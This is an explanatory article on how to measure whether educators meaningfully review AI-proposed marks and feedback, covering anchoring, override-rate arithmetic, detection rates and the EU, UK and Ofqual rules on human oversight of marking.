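# Measuring meaningful human control over AI recommendations in educational decisions

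## How educators review AI recommendations

Schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to propose decisions about students for an educator to finalise. The most familiar use is marking, where the system reads a student's exam answers (a script) and proposes a mark. Similar systems draft feedback on essays, score the essays in university applications, suggest which level of a course a new student should enter (placement), warn that a student is likely to fail, or flag a piece of work as possible misconduct. A recommendation is the mark, comment, flag or placement that the system proposes for one student or one piece of work. The reviewer is the educator who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision.

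Most published evidence on how educators review AI recommendations concerns grading. Less of it concerns feedback on written work, and far less concerns other decisions. Results from grading may not apply to those other decisions. A second examiner can re-mark a script the same afternoon, but nobody knows whether a warning that a student will fail was right until the term ends, and by then an adviser's phone call may have changed the outcome.

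### A course with 1,000 scripts

For example, an AI system might propose marks for a course's 1,000 exam scripts, each marked out of 10. It proposes 7 for one script, but the reviewer reads the answer, thinks it deserves less and enters 5. Her decision is an override, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. If she had left the 7 in place, the log would read "approved".

Checking whether she was right requires a reference mark, which is the mark treated as correct when measuring. Unlike a multiple-choice question, an essay has no answer key, so an exam board can use the mark of its most senior examiner or of several independent experts. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, points out that such a mark differs from an objectively correct one, since several marks for the same essay may be legitimate. Suppose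 independent experts settle on 5 for script 412.

Even careful markers often give the same answer different marks. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people marked the same 57 quizzes with the same rubric, the written list of marking criteria, and gave identical scores on only about 45% of the 171 answers. Measurement therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference mark that still counts as correct. Script 412 has a reference mark of 5, so with a tolerance of one mark, a 4, 5 or 6 is correct and the AI system's 7 is wrong. Suppose that, with this tolerance, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and 900 are correct. In a real course, nobody would know those two numbers without marking the scripts again. A moderator, an educator who checks proposed or awarded marks to keep standards consistent across markers, usually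 sees only a sample.

The reviewer may fail to correct the AI's 7 even if she would have given a 5 unaided. One possible reason is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen shifts their own estimate towards it. She reads the answer carefully but starts from 7 and settles on 6. A colleague's 7 in the margin would have the same effect. Another is automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than it needs. In this case she skims the answer, notices nothing alarming and approves the 7. The approved 7 is an error under the one-mark tolerance. The anchored 6 counts as correct and is logged as an override, so neither the error rate nor the override rate reveals the anchoring.

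### The AI proposes and the educator confirms

In the simplest workflow, the AI system first applies the rubric to the script and displays a mark with a short justification. The reviewer then opens the script with that mark beside it and approves, revises or rejects the mark.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose a version of this for a university mathematics exam and add a step in which the software compares marks across students and flags inconsistent ones for the instructor. They tested the AI marks but not the approval step. Most of their comparisons covered 28 students. Even the best model set-up had a typical error (root mean squared error, averaged over seven questions) of about 36% of the gap between the highest and lowest human score on a question, so a reviewer in such a course would have many marks to correct.

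The log can store the AI system's recommendation, the final mark, the reviewer's name and the time, but not the mark the reviewer would have given alone, because she saw the AI's mark before forming her own. If she leaves a 7 unchanged, she may have fully agreed with it or may not have read the work. Williamson identifies anchoring and uncritical review as the risks of having a person review every AI mark, and also expects no efficiency gain.

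To discourage instructors from accepting AI comments passively, *CoGrader* (2025), a system for grading project reports, requires each comment to include an excerpt from the student's report as evidence. In *Pensieve Grader*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their own company's product for grading handwritten science and mathematics work, which lets the instructor choose whether AI marks need manual confirmation. An instructor may leave homework entirely to the software, or check only the marks to which the software assigns lower confidence. A course that uses these options can end up with final marks that no educator has looked at.

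Overrides are even harder to count when AI drafts feedback. In *AICoFe* (2026), a feedback system for higher education, the teacher builds the final comment by picking sentences or paragraphs from drafts by three large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Because there is no single recommendation for the final comment to match or depart from, anyone counting overrides must first define an override.

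### The educator judges first

The reviewer can also mark the script before seeing the recommendation. She reads script 412, saves a 5, and only then sees the AI system's 7. She may keep her mark or change it. The log holds her first mark, the recommendation and her final mark. If she ends on 6, the log shows that she moved one mark towards the recommendation. In the propose-and-confirm workflow, the same 6 would look like a one-mark correction of the AI system.

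Reviewers are sometimes right to move towards the AI system's mark. In interviews for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, held before they built a feedback tool for economics essays, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) had five experienced teaching assistants write their comments as usual and then compare them with AI-written ones. Several realised that they had missed a student's error, or a passage that met the rubric. When the log shows that a reviewer changed their mind, someone still has to ask whether the reviewer found something in the script or simply deferred to the AI system's mark.

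When educators mark work before seeing the AI system's mark, the two marks can also be compared fairly. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) used this kind of blind review for 20 handwritten computer graphics exams, each worth 20 marks. The AI and human totals differed by 0.85 marks on average, and the AI totals averaged 0.68 marks higher. These figures would mean little if the human marker had started from the AI marks. Because there was only one human marker, they show how much the marks differed but not which were right.

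The educator still has to read all 1,000 scripts in this workflow. It also depends on an honest first mark. A tired marker can enter a rough guess just to reveal the AI system's answer, and the log will record that guess as an independent judgement.

### The AI as second marker

The workflow that saves the most human time on double marking is one in which a person and an AI system mark the same work separately, and a second person reviews only the work on which their marks differ.

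Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, uses an AI model to help score its admissions essays. Each applicant writes four short essays (Fortune, 2025). Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the new procedure, one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, 2025). The university says that the AI model only confirms the human reader's scores and that admissions staff make every final decision.

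Under the same approach, with a limit of one mark, script 412 goes to another educator if the human gives it 5 and the AI gives it 7, but not if both give it 7, even though the reference mark is 5. The log is therefore most useful for disagreements, where it can record two separate marks and a third person's resolution. When the first two marks agree, the case closes and any error they share goes undetected. An agreed mark also doesn't count as an approval in the earlier sense, because the human marker never saw a recommendation.

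According to Williamson, parallel marking avoids anchoring, provided that whoever resolves a disagreement can weigh the likely errors of both the human marker and the AI system. The working paper also recommends monitoring whether disagreements affect some groups of students more often than others. Protection from anchoring is weaker at the resolution stage if the resolver sees both marks before reading the script.

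*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), a study of physics olympiad scripts, also concludes that AI works best as a second reader and audit tool. The study compared the AI's marks with the official scores after moderation. No second examiner marked the same scripts independently, so the study cannot show whether the AI's marks differed more from the official scores than another examiner's would have.

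### What the reviewer sees on screen

After their interviews, Lu and colleagues built a tool called FeedbackWriter. Eleven teaching assistants used it between January and April 2025 in an introductory economics course with 354 students at the University of Michigan. The left side of the screen shows the student's essay, with highlights on the sentences that the AI system links to each rubric item. The right side lists the rubric items, each with a colour-coded checkbox already set to the AI system's judgement of whether the essay meets the item. Below each checkbox are two suggested comments, one that the AI system wrote for this essay and one that the instructors supplied from earlier semesters.

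The assistant can reverse the judgement, which switches the suggested comment between praise and a hint for improvement. Lu and colleagues left the final comment box empty at the start to discourage overreliance, and nothing reaches the student until the assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something. The AI system's judgement, by contrast, stands unless the assistant changes it, so accepting it takes no deliberate act.

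### What "approved" leaves open

Lu and colleagues report that the assistants approved 21,523 of the AI system's judgements, or 88.7%, and corrected 2,747. "Approved" appears to mean "left unchanged", because the logged actions that they list include flipping a judgement but no separate act of agreeing with one. Some evidence suggests that the assistants did check the judgements. They said in interviews that they made up their own minds before consulting the AI system, they used the judgements to assign scores, and they spent about as long on each essay as they did without AI suggestions. But the claim that they decided first is their own account, and the screen showed them the AI system's judgement from the start. One assistant also preferred a strict AI system to a lenient one, explaining, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

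A judgement that the assistants left unchanged may still be wrong. An expert separately judged 60 of the essays, and the AI system matched the expert on 84.6% of the rubric items. The expert's sample differs from the set the assistants reviewed, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the number of missed errors.

Suppose the log for the 1,000-script course shows 950 approvals and 50 overrides. A reviewer could have produced it by reading every script and changing 50 marks, or by opening only 50 scripts, changing those marks, and approving the other 950 in a single batch. If the log stores only the decisions, there is no way to tell from it which happened. Where rules require human judgement in marking, as Ofqual's do, that log may be the only evidence that anyone exercised that judgement.

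*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI with teachers in the Puget Sound region of Washington state, who helped shape the platform's design as they used it. Nineteen teachers tried the grading tool in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. In the median classroom, the AI graded 92.2% of submissions. Teachers could let students see the AI feedback and resubmit before any teacher review, so a recommendation could affect a student's work before a teacher had checked it.

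Some of these teachers clearly looked at the tool's output. One noticed that it had scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point assessment, and another noticed that it took off points for things outside the rubric. An engineering teacher described the tool as a new teaching assistant whose first pass still needed the teacher's final decision. When a science teacher asked students whether the AI system could grade all their work, they said no because they wanted to know that the teacher was reading it.

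All of that comes from surveys, discussions and interviews, and only 13 of the 19 teachers returned the survey on their assessments. The platform logged assignments, submissions, AI grading, resubmissions and whether the teacher had used it to return feedback. Tian and colleagues did not list a field for whether the teacher had opened the student's work first.

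## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control requires that the educator's own reasons, and not the AI system's recommendation alone, determine the decision, and that the educator can answer for it. A teacher can open a student's work, glance down the page and still take the mark from the AI system. A log entry recording that the teacher opened the work would help, but it would not show who made the decision.

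The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Opponents of those weapons feared a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody is answerable for it. They demanded that humans keep meaningful control but did not specify what that control would consist of.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to see that others may hold them responsible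 for its effects.

*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* builds on "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility. In the best-known version, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person guides an action if it comes from their own way of deciding, and if that way of deciding would respond to a good reason to act differently. The second condition is hard to measure because such a reason may never come up.

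In marking, the relevant reasons are the ones an educator would give for a mark, such as the rubric's criteria and what the student wrote. Suppose a student solves a problem by a valid method that the rubric does not mention. The decision tracks the educator's reasons if the final mark gives credit for the method, but not if the AI system deducts two marks for a missing step and the deduction stands because nobody checked it. Tracing holds if a particular person knows roughly how the AI system marks and where it tends to fail, can explain the mark to the student from the work itself, and accepts that the student may hold her responsible for it.

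Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole arrangement of people and software. An exam board could arguably meet both conditions by building its senior examiners' criteria into the software and making the chief examiner answerable for the results, even if no educator saw script 412. The definition of control used for measuring review is narrower because it concerns the reasons and answerability of the educator who makes the decision. A course might fail this narrower test and still mark its students well. But if a course tells students that an educator reviews every mark, that is a claim about the educator, which can be tested only with the narrower definition.

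### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least five things before she can exercise control.

| Precondition | What it means in marking | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can change the mark, and the change stands | Software permissions, written policy, earlier changes that stood |
| Competence | She knows the subject, the rubric and the AI system's usual errors | Qualifications, training records, results on practice scripts |
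| Time | Her workload allows her to read the work | Paid hours, number of scripts, timestamps |
| Information | She sees the whole script and the rubric, not only a mark and a summary | Screen design, a log of the pages she opened |
| Independence | She can form her own view, and disagreeing costs her nothing | A mark saved before she sees the recommendation; otherwise very little |

Course staff can check whether a reviewer has enough authority, time and information before any marking starts. For example, a reviewer paid for 20 hours to check 1,000 scripts has 72 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes five minutes, she can read only 240 of them, however well trained she is.

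Competence is harder to establish from records, because a certificate shows that a reviewer attended a course, not that she can spot a wrong mark in organic chemistry. Independence is the hardest of the five to document. If a head of department gets annoyed whenever a reviewer's changes delay the results, no log will record it. Even complete records show only that the reviewer could have exercised control, not whether she did.

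### Trust, agreement, reliance and accuracy

Surveys can measure how much teachers trust an AI system, but that attitude doesn't determine whether they check its marks. A teacher who deeply distrusts the system may still approve every mark because she has no time to check them, and one who trusts it may check them all.

Agreement means that two marks match, or nearly match. This can happen because the script was read twice independently or because one mark was copied from the other. Reliance means using the recommendation to reach the decision, and it is compatible with control. If an AI comment points to an error that a teaching assistant missed, as happened in Lu and colleagues' interviews, she can go back to the essay, find the error and change her own comment. She has relied on the AI system, but she can give the reason for the change herself.

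Accuracy is how close the final marks come to the reference marks. An accurate AI system can produce accurate final marks without any help from the reviewer. A reviewer who misunderstands the rubric can decide every mark by her own reasoning and still be wrong. Giving her more control would not help her students, who need a better marker.

### Four reviewers

Suppose first that all 1,000 of the AI system's recommendations are correct, and one reviewer approves them all without reading a script. Every student gets the right mark, but she has no control over the marks because her reasons played no part in them. Her lack of control may not matter that day to a student whose mark is right. But the marks are right only because of the AI system's quality, which nobody in the course has checked. If the supplier updates the model next month and it begins to favour long answers, this reviewer will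 approve those marks as well. She also can't explain a mark to a student who asks about it.

Another reviewer reads each of the same 1,000 scripts against the rubric, decides on a mark and finds that the AI system's mark is right every time. She has control if she would have changed a wrong mark, even though her log looks the same as the first reviewer's.

A reviewer who overrides at random fails in a different way. Suppose that, in the course where 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, she picks 100 scripts at random and changes their marks. Her override rate of 10% looks healthy and happens to match the AI system's error rate, but her choice of which marks to change does not depend on the students' work. On average, only 10 of her changes fall on wrong recommendations, and the other 90 fall on correct ones.

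Finally, suppose a reviewer correctly judges that script 412 deserves a 5 but cannot change the 7 in the software. If she can send the script to a colleague with the authority to change the mark, the two of them may have control together, and anyone measuring that control also needs to examine what the colleague does. If she can't, the student gets a 7 with the reviewer's name beside it, and the reviewer may even take the blame for a mark she could not change.

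### Had the recommendation been wrong

A reviewer who reads each recommendation and one who approves everything differ only in what they would have done with a wrong recommendation. Most measures of control in use are indirect ways to estimate whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the recommendation had been wrong.

A little notation makes the question more exact. Let *m* be the mark that the reviewer would give the script unaided, *r* the recommendation and *D* her final mark. A simple model is

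*D* = *m* + *a*(*r* − *m*),

where *a* is the weight she gives to the recommendation, from 0 to 1. If *a* is 1, she enters whatever the AI system proposes. If *a* is 0, the recommendation has no effect on her. For script 412, with *m* = 5 and *r* = 7, a reviewer with *a* = 0.5 enters a 6, which is the anchored mark from the earlier example.

Deference and a change of mind after a second look at the script both move *D* closer to *r*, so a weight above 0 does not by itself show that she deferred.

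Assessing a reviewer's control requires asking both whether she would have changed a wrong recommendation and whether she would have left a correct one alone. A reviewer who overrides at random might well change a wrong recommendation, but she would be just as likely to change a correct one. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, addresses the first question. The false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that she changes to a wrong decision, addresses the second.

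A reviewer's control also depends on the size of the error. A teacher who would catch a mark of 20 on a 10-point assessment might miss a 7 that should be a 5. Anyone who claims that a reviewer has control should therefore specify the kind of error she can be expected to catch.

Researchers can't answer the question directly for a single decision, because a reviewer who has seen script 412 with a 5 beside it can't then judge it afresh with a 7. They have to estimate the answer across many scripts or reviewers, for instance by deliberately placing wrong recommendations among real ones.

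### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists them by area. The education entries cover AI systems intended for four uses, at all levels of education and vocational training:

- determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
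- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests

Marking exams and scoring application essays are clearly on this list, and many placement tools probably are too. Software that flags a coursework essay as machine-written is less clearly covered, because the entry on misconduct refers to tests. The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk. Recital 53 gives the example of software that compares a teacher's finished marks with her usual pattern and flags anomalies. An AI system that proposes the mark would have trouble qualifying for this exemption.

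These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system or to override its output. The copy of the Act at activeMind.legal also lists the ability to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or university, to assign oversight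 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Four of the five preconditions have a fairly clear counterpart in these articles. The exception is time, unless "support" includes it. Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do, so on the wording of its list alone, the reviewer who approves 1,000 marks unread could still count as a properly equipped overseer. However, under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and approving marks unread does little to achieve that.

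### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

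The word "solely" leaves unclear whether a decision still counts as automated if a human rubber-stamps it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than token, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The same guidelines list university admission among the decisions that can affect someone significantly, but it would be much harder to argue that a weekly quiz mark has such an effect.

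In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a university that nearly always follows an AI system's admission score might be relying on an automated decision, even though an officer signs each letter. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

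In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

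A decision made without meaningful human involvement can still be lawful. For significant decisions that do not use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity, UK law mostly requires safeguards. The organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

### Exam rules in England

Ofqual's rules apply to qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, but not to university degrees. In its policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) states that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations, partly because this fails the requirement for human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual also adopted a precautionary principle because bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair.

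Ofqual updated the paper on 16 July 2026. In *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, relays Ofqual's notice that its approach "remains the same".

A ban on AI as the sole marker does not specify how much a human has to do. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks or reviews marking by using criteria to judge a student's attainment. That excludes a reviewer who only clicks "approve", at least in spirit. Williamson goes a little further than the 2024 policy paper and calls using AI as a "sole or primary marker" non-compliant. A ruling is needed on whether an AI system is the primary marker when it proposes every mark and a human approves them. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement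 that would be sufficient for accountability "a key regulatory question".

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents large UK exam boards, has a stricter rule for work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) requires a human assessor who uses an AI tool to review all of the work, decide what mark it deserves regardless of the tool's result, and remain responsible for that mark. A school that read only the scripts on which the AI system had low confidence would break this rule. The awarding organisation NCFE's *Using AI with confidence guidance* also requires centres to give guidance on resolving differences between the assessor and the AI system.

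None of these laws or rules sets a numerical test of meaningful review in education, such as a minimum override rate, detection rate or reading time. Article 14 contains one number, requiring two people to separately verify certain biometric identifications, but this does not apply to marking. JCQ comes closest by requiring the assessor to review all the work, but it does not specify how well she must review it.

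### Academic judgement in universities

A separate difficulty in England and Wales is that the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the independent scheme for university students' complaints from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which runs the scheme, takes this to mean a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Academic judgement normally includes marks, so a student can complain that the university ignored its marking procedure, but not that a mark of 58 should have been 65.

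Universities and students could dispute whether this protection covers marks that an AI system proposes. A university can argue that the lecturer wrote the rubric, reviewed the proposed mark and adopted it, so the mark rests on her expertise as it would if a teaching assistant had proposed it. A student can reply that the lecturer approved 950 marks in a batch and no academic ever formed an opinion of this essay, so there is no academic judgement to protect. The student's argument seems stronger if the lecturer read nothing, and the university's if she marked the essay before seeing the recommendation. Most disputes would fall between these two cases. The 2004 Act offers no test for them, and a log that records only "approved" would help neither side much.

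### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues, partly from experiments on automation bias, that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. If he is right, the requirement doesn't protect anyone from a flawed algorithm, and it makes the algorithm easier to adopt because officials can answer every objection by pointing to the human. It also shifts responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the front-line worker who failed to catch its mistakes.

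Something similar could easily happen in a university. A department that knows its AI system gets about one mark in ten wrong would not use it without a reviewer. Once it has a reviewer, it uses the system, gives her 72 seconds to check each script, and can blame her when a student appeals. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise complains that people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

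Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as promising for European policy.

The main reply to Green is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to do this for Article 14, whose requirements include understanding the system's limitations and knowing when not to use its output. A university could check such requirements with a form on which the reviewer ticks "I am aware of automation bias". It could also give her 50 exam scripts, some with AI recommendations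 known to be wrong, and count how many errors she corrects. Green's criticism fully applies to the form. A good result on the scripts would be some evidence against his claim that people can't perform this oversight, at least for that reviewer, subject and version of the AI system.

Anyone who makes this reply accepts much of Green's argument, because he also asks for evidence that oversight works. They still disagree about who has to produce that evidence and when. Under Green's proposal, a department could not use the AI system until it had tested its reviewers. Under England's current rules, a school can use AI to help with marking as long as a human assessor reviews all the work and sets the mark. Nobody has to show beforehand that the assessor would notice a wrong recommendation.

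## Override rates

The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from a review log. It is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed, so 50 overrides in the 1,000-script course give a rate of 5%. The rate depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how well the reviewer checks it, and what the course chooses to count. It is therefore risky for a course leader to take a very low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, or a higher one as a sign that reviewers think for themselves.

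### Which recommendations count

An instructor using Yang and colleagues' Pensieve Grader can choose to check only the marks with lower confidence. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scripts, a reviewer opens the 200 with lower confidence and changes 40 of their marks. Her override rate is 20% of the marks she reviewed, or 4% of all the marks. The 4% is misleading because it counts the 800 marks she never saw as accepted. The 20% is correct for the 200 scripts, but she would probably change far fewer of the other 800 if she read them. A course that reports her override rate should also report how many marks nobody reviewed.

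Selection affects the override rate for the computer graphics exams in AlGhamdi too, because only questions on which the separate human and AI marks differed by at least half a mark got a second look. This produced 19 cases from eight of the 20 exams. AlGhamdi labels seven of them overrides of the AI's mark, and in eight others the human mark changed to match the AI's. Seven out of 19 is 37%, but the rate would be much lower if the denominator included every question the AI system marked. In one further case, the human mark for a drawing stood because the AI system had awarded too much. AlGhamdi lists this case as "confirmed", but the final mark differs from the AI's, so it would count as an override under the definition used here.

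A single rate for a whole course can also hide large differences between reviewers. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 AI-drafted comments on short student answers with the versions that 117 teachers sent. The teachers changed 22.2% of the drafts, but 57 teachers changed none, while the most active tenth changed roughly two-thirds of theirs. The overall rate also gives more weight to teachers who used the tool a lot. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have reviewed far more than the rest.

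These teachers first tagged each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the AI system used the tag to draft feedback that they could edit. A teacher who sent the draft unchanged had therefore still made the main judgement herself. When teachers did edit, they often simplified the text, and the average edited comment shrank from 48 words to 41. Shortening a comment counts as an override, even though it may not correct an error.

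### What counts as a change

The override rate in *PyEvalAI* (2025) depends on which changes are counted. The study tested an AI tool that marks exercises and writes feedback on them. Twenty computer science students submitted 277 solutions to practice questions for a numerical mathematics exam, and human tutors checked all the tool's output. The tutors changed only the score in 24 cases, only the feedback in 22, and both in 71. The override rate is therefore 34.3% for scores, 33.6% for feedback, and 42.2% if any change counts.

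For marks, a course must also decide whether to count every change or only those that cross a grade boundary. In the study of *CoGrader*, a score of 85 or more was an A and a score of 80 to 84 was an A-minus. A log that counts only grade changes would include a correction from 86 to 84 but omit a larger one from 81 to 84. Grade changes matter more to students, since the grade is usually what appears on their record. But the number of grade changes depends partly on how many marks lie near a boundary, so a course should report both counts.

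Neither count shows how far the marks moved. With *r* as the recommendation and *D* as the final mark, as before, there are two common averages over *n* reviewed scripts:

mean signed change = (1/*n*) × Σ(*D* − *r*)

mean absolute change = (1/*n*) × Σ|*D* − *r*|

The signed average shows whether reviewers tend to raise or lower marks, and the absolute average shows how much they change marks, regardless of direction. If a reviewer raises one student's mark by two and lowers another's by two, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is two. On one of AlGhamdi's exams, two one-mark overrides in opposite directions left the total unchanged.

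*PyEvalAI* reported an average difference of −0.14% between AI and human scores and presented this as a sign that the AI system had no significant bias. But the standard deviation was 20.73%. Since 182 of the 277 scores did not change, the whole spread comes from the other 95, whose root-mean-square difference works out at about 35 percentage points. Those are large corrections for the students concerned, and the average is near zero because increases and decreases almost cancel out.

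Upward and downward overrides should also be counted separately, because reviewers may catch one kind of error more easily than the other. The teaching assistants in Lu and colleagues' study, for example, found it easier to correct the AI system when it was too strict than to notice when it was too lenient. If nearly all the overrides in a log raise marks, the AI system may be too strict, or the reviewer may be missing errors that favour students. Appeals are unlikely to reveal the second problem, since few students appeal a mark for being too high.

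### The formula behind the rate

Once a course has settled what to count, it can split the override rate into changes to wrong recommendations and changes to correct ones. Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* her false override rate. Out of *N* recommendations, *eN* are wrong, and she corrects *d* × *eN* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are correct, and she spoils *f* × (1 − *e*)*N* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate, *o*:

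override rate = (AI error rate × detection rate) + (AI accuracy × false override rate)

*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is exact for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an essay meets a rubric item, because changing a judgement always corrects a wrong one or spoils a right one. With marks, a reviewer can also make a change that doesn't affect whether the mark is correct. If the reference mark is 5 and the tolerance is one mark, changing a 7 to an 8 leaves it wrong, and changing a 5 to a 6 leaves it correct. Both are overrides, but the first is not a detection and the second is not a false override. A full account would add a separate term for each, but the examples below omit them unless otherwise stated.

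The log gives one number, *o*, and the formula has three unknowns. Very different situations can produce an override rate of 6%:

| AI error rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No errors to detect | 6% | 6% |
| 6% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 6% |

In the second row, the reviewer catches every error. In the last row, she misses four out of five, and 24% of the final marks are wrong. More data from the same log would make the 6% override rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which row is correct.

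### Two reviewers at 6%

The two middle rows with a 10% error rate describe two reviewers of the course in which 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A corrects 60 of the errors and leaves every correct mark alone. Reviewer B changes 6% of the marks at random. On average, six of B's changes fall on wrong marks and 54 on correct ones. B corrects at most six errors on average, because a random change can replace one wrong mark with another.

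| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 60 | At most 6 |
| Correct marks spoiled | 0 | 54 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong marks at the end | 40 | At least 148 |

Without a reviewer, 100 marks would have been wrong. Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but A removes more than half of those errors, while B adds at least 48 more.

Now suppose the supplier improves the AI system, so that only 20 of the next 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A still corrects 60% of the errors, which is now 12, so her override rate falls from 6% to 1.2%. Reviewer B goes on changing marks at random and stays at 6%. A head of department who looked only at the override rates might warn Reviewer A about rubber-stamping and leave Reviewer B alone.

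A minimum override rate would make this worse. If the department required at least 5%, Reviewer A would have to change 38 more marks. Only the eight errors she overlooked remain, so at least 30 of those changes would be to correct marks.

### A falling rate in a real course

In the study by Lu and colleagues, the assistants reversed about 4.6 of the AI system's roughly 35 judgements per essay on the first assignment, but only about 0.7 per essay on the second. Lu and colleagues say the override rate fell because they and the instructors had refined the rubrics and spelled out what students needed to show, which made the AI system's judgements more accurate.

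That explanation is plausible, and it would make the assistants resemble Reviewer A after the supplier's update. But the formula also allows for the assistants having caught a smaller share of the errors on the second assignment, or having made fewer unnecessary changes. The study also split the 11 assistants into two groups that each used the AI tool for only one assignment, so different people used it on each. Separate accuracy figures for the two assignments would help to decide between these explanations, but Lu and colleagues report their expert's check only for both assignments together.

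A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating. If the rate drops by four-fifths in a month, something has changed in the AI system, the work, the reviewers or the way the software counts overrides. Re-marking a few dozen scripts from before and after the drop would show whether the AI system had improved.

### When the AI error rate is known

An independent estimate of the AI's error rate puts an upper limit on a reviewer's detection rate. She can't have corrected more errors than she made changes, so her detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate (*o*/*e*). With an override rate of 6% and an error rate of 10%, the limit is 60%. Reviewer A reaches this limit because every change she made corrected an error, while Reviewer B falls far below it.

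The same reasoning gives a minimum rate of false overrides for yes-or-no judgements. If a reviewer changes 30% of the recommendations and only 10% were wrong, she made at least 20% of all the recommendations wrong when they had been correct. Since 90% were correct to begin with, her false override rate is at least 22%. This minimum may not hold for marks, because some changes might only replace one acceptable mark with another.

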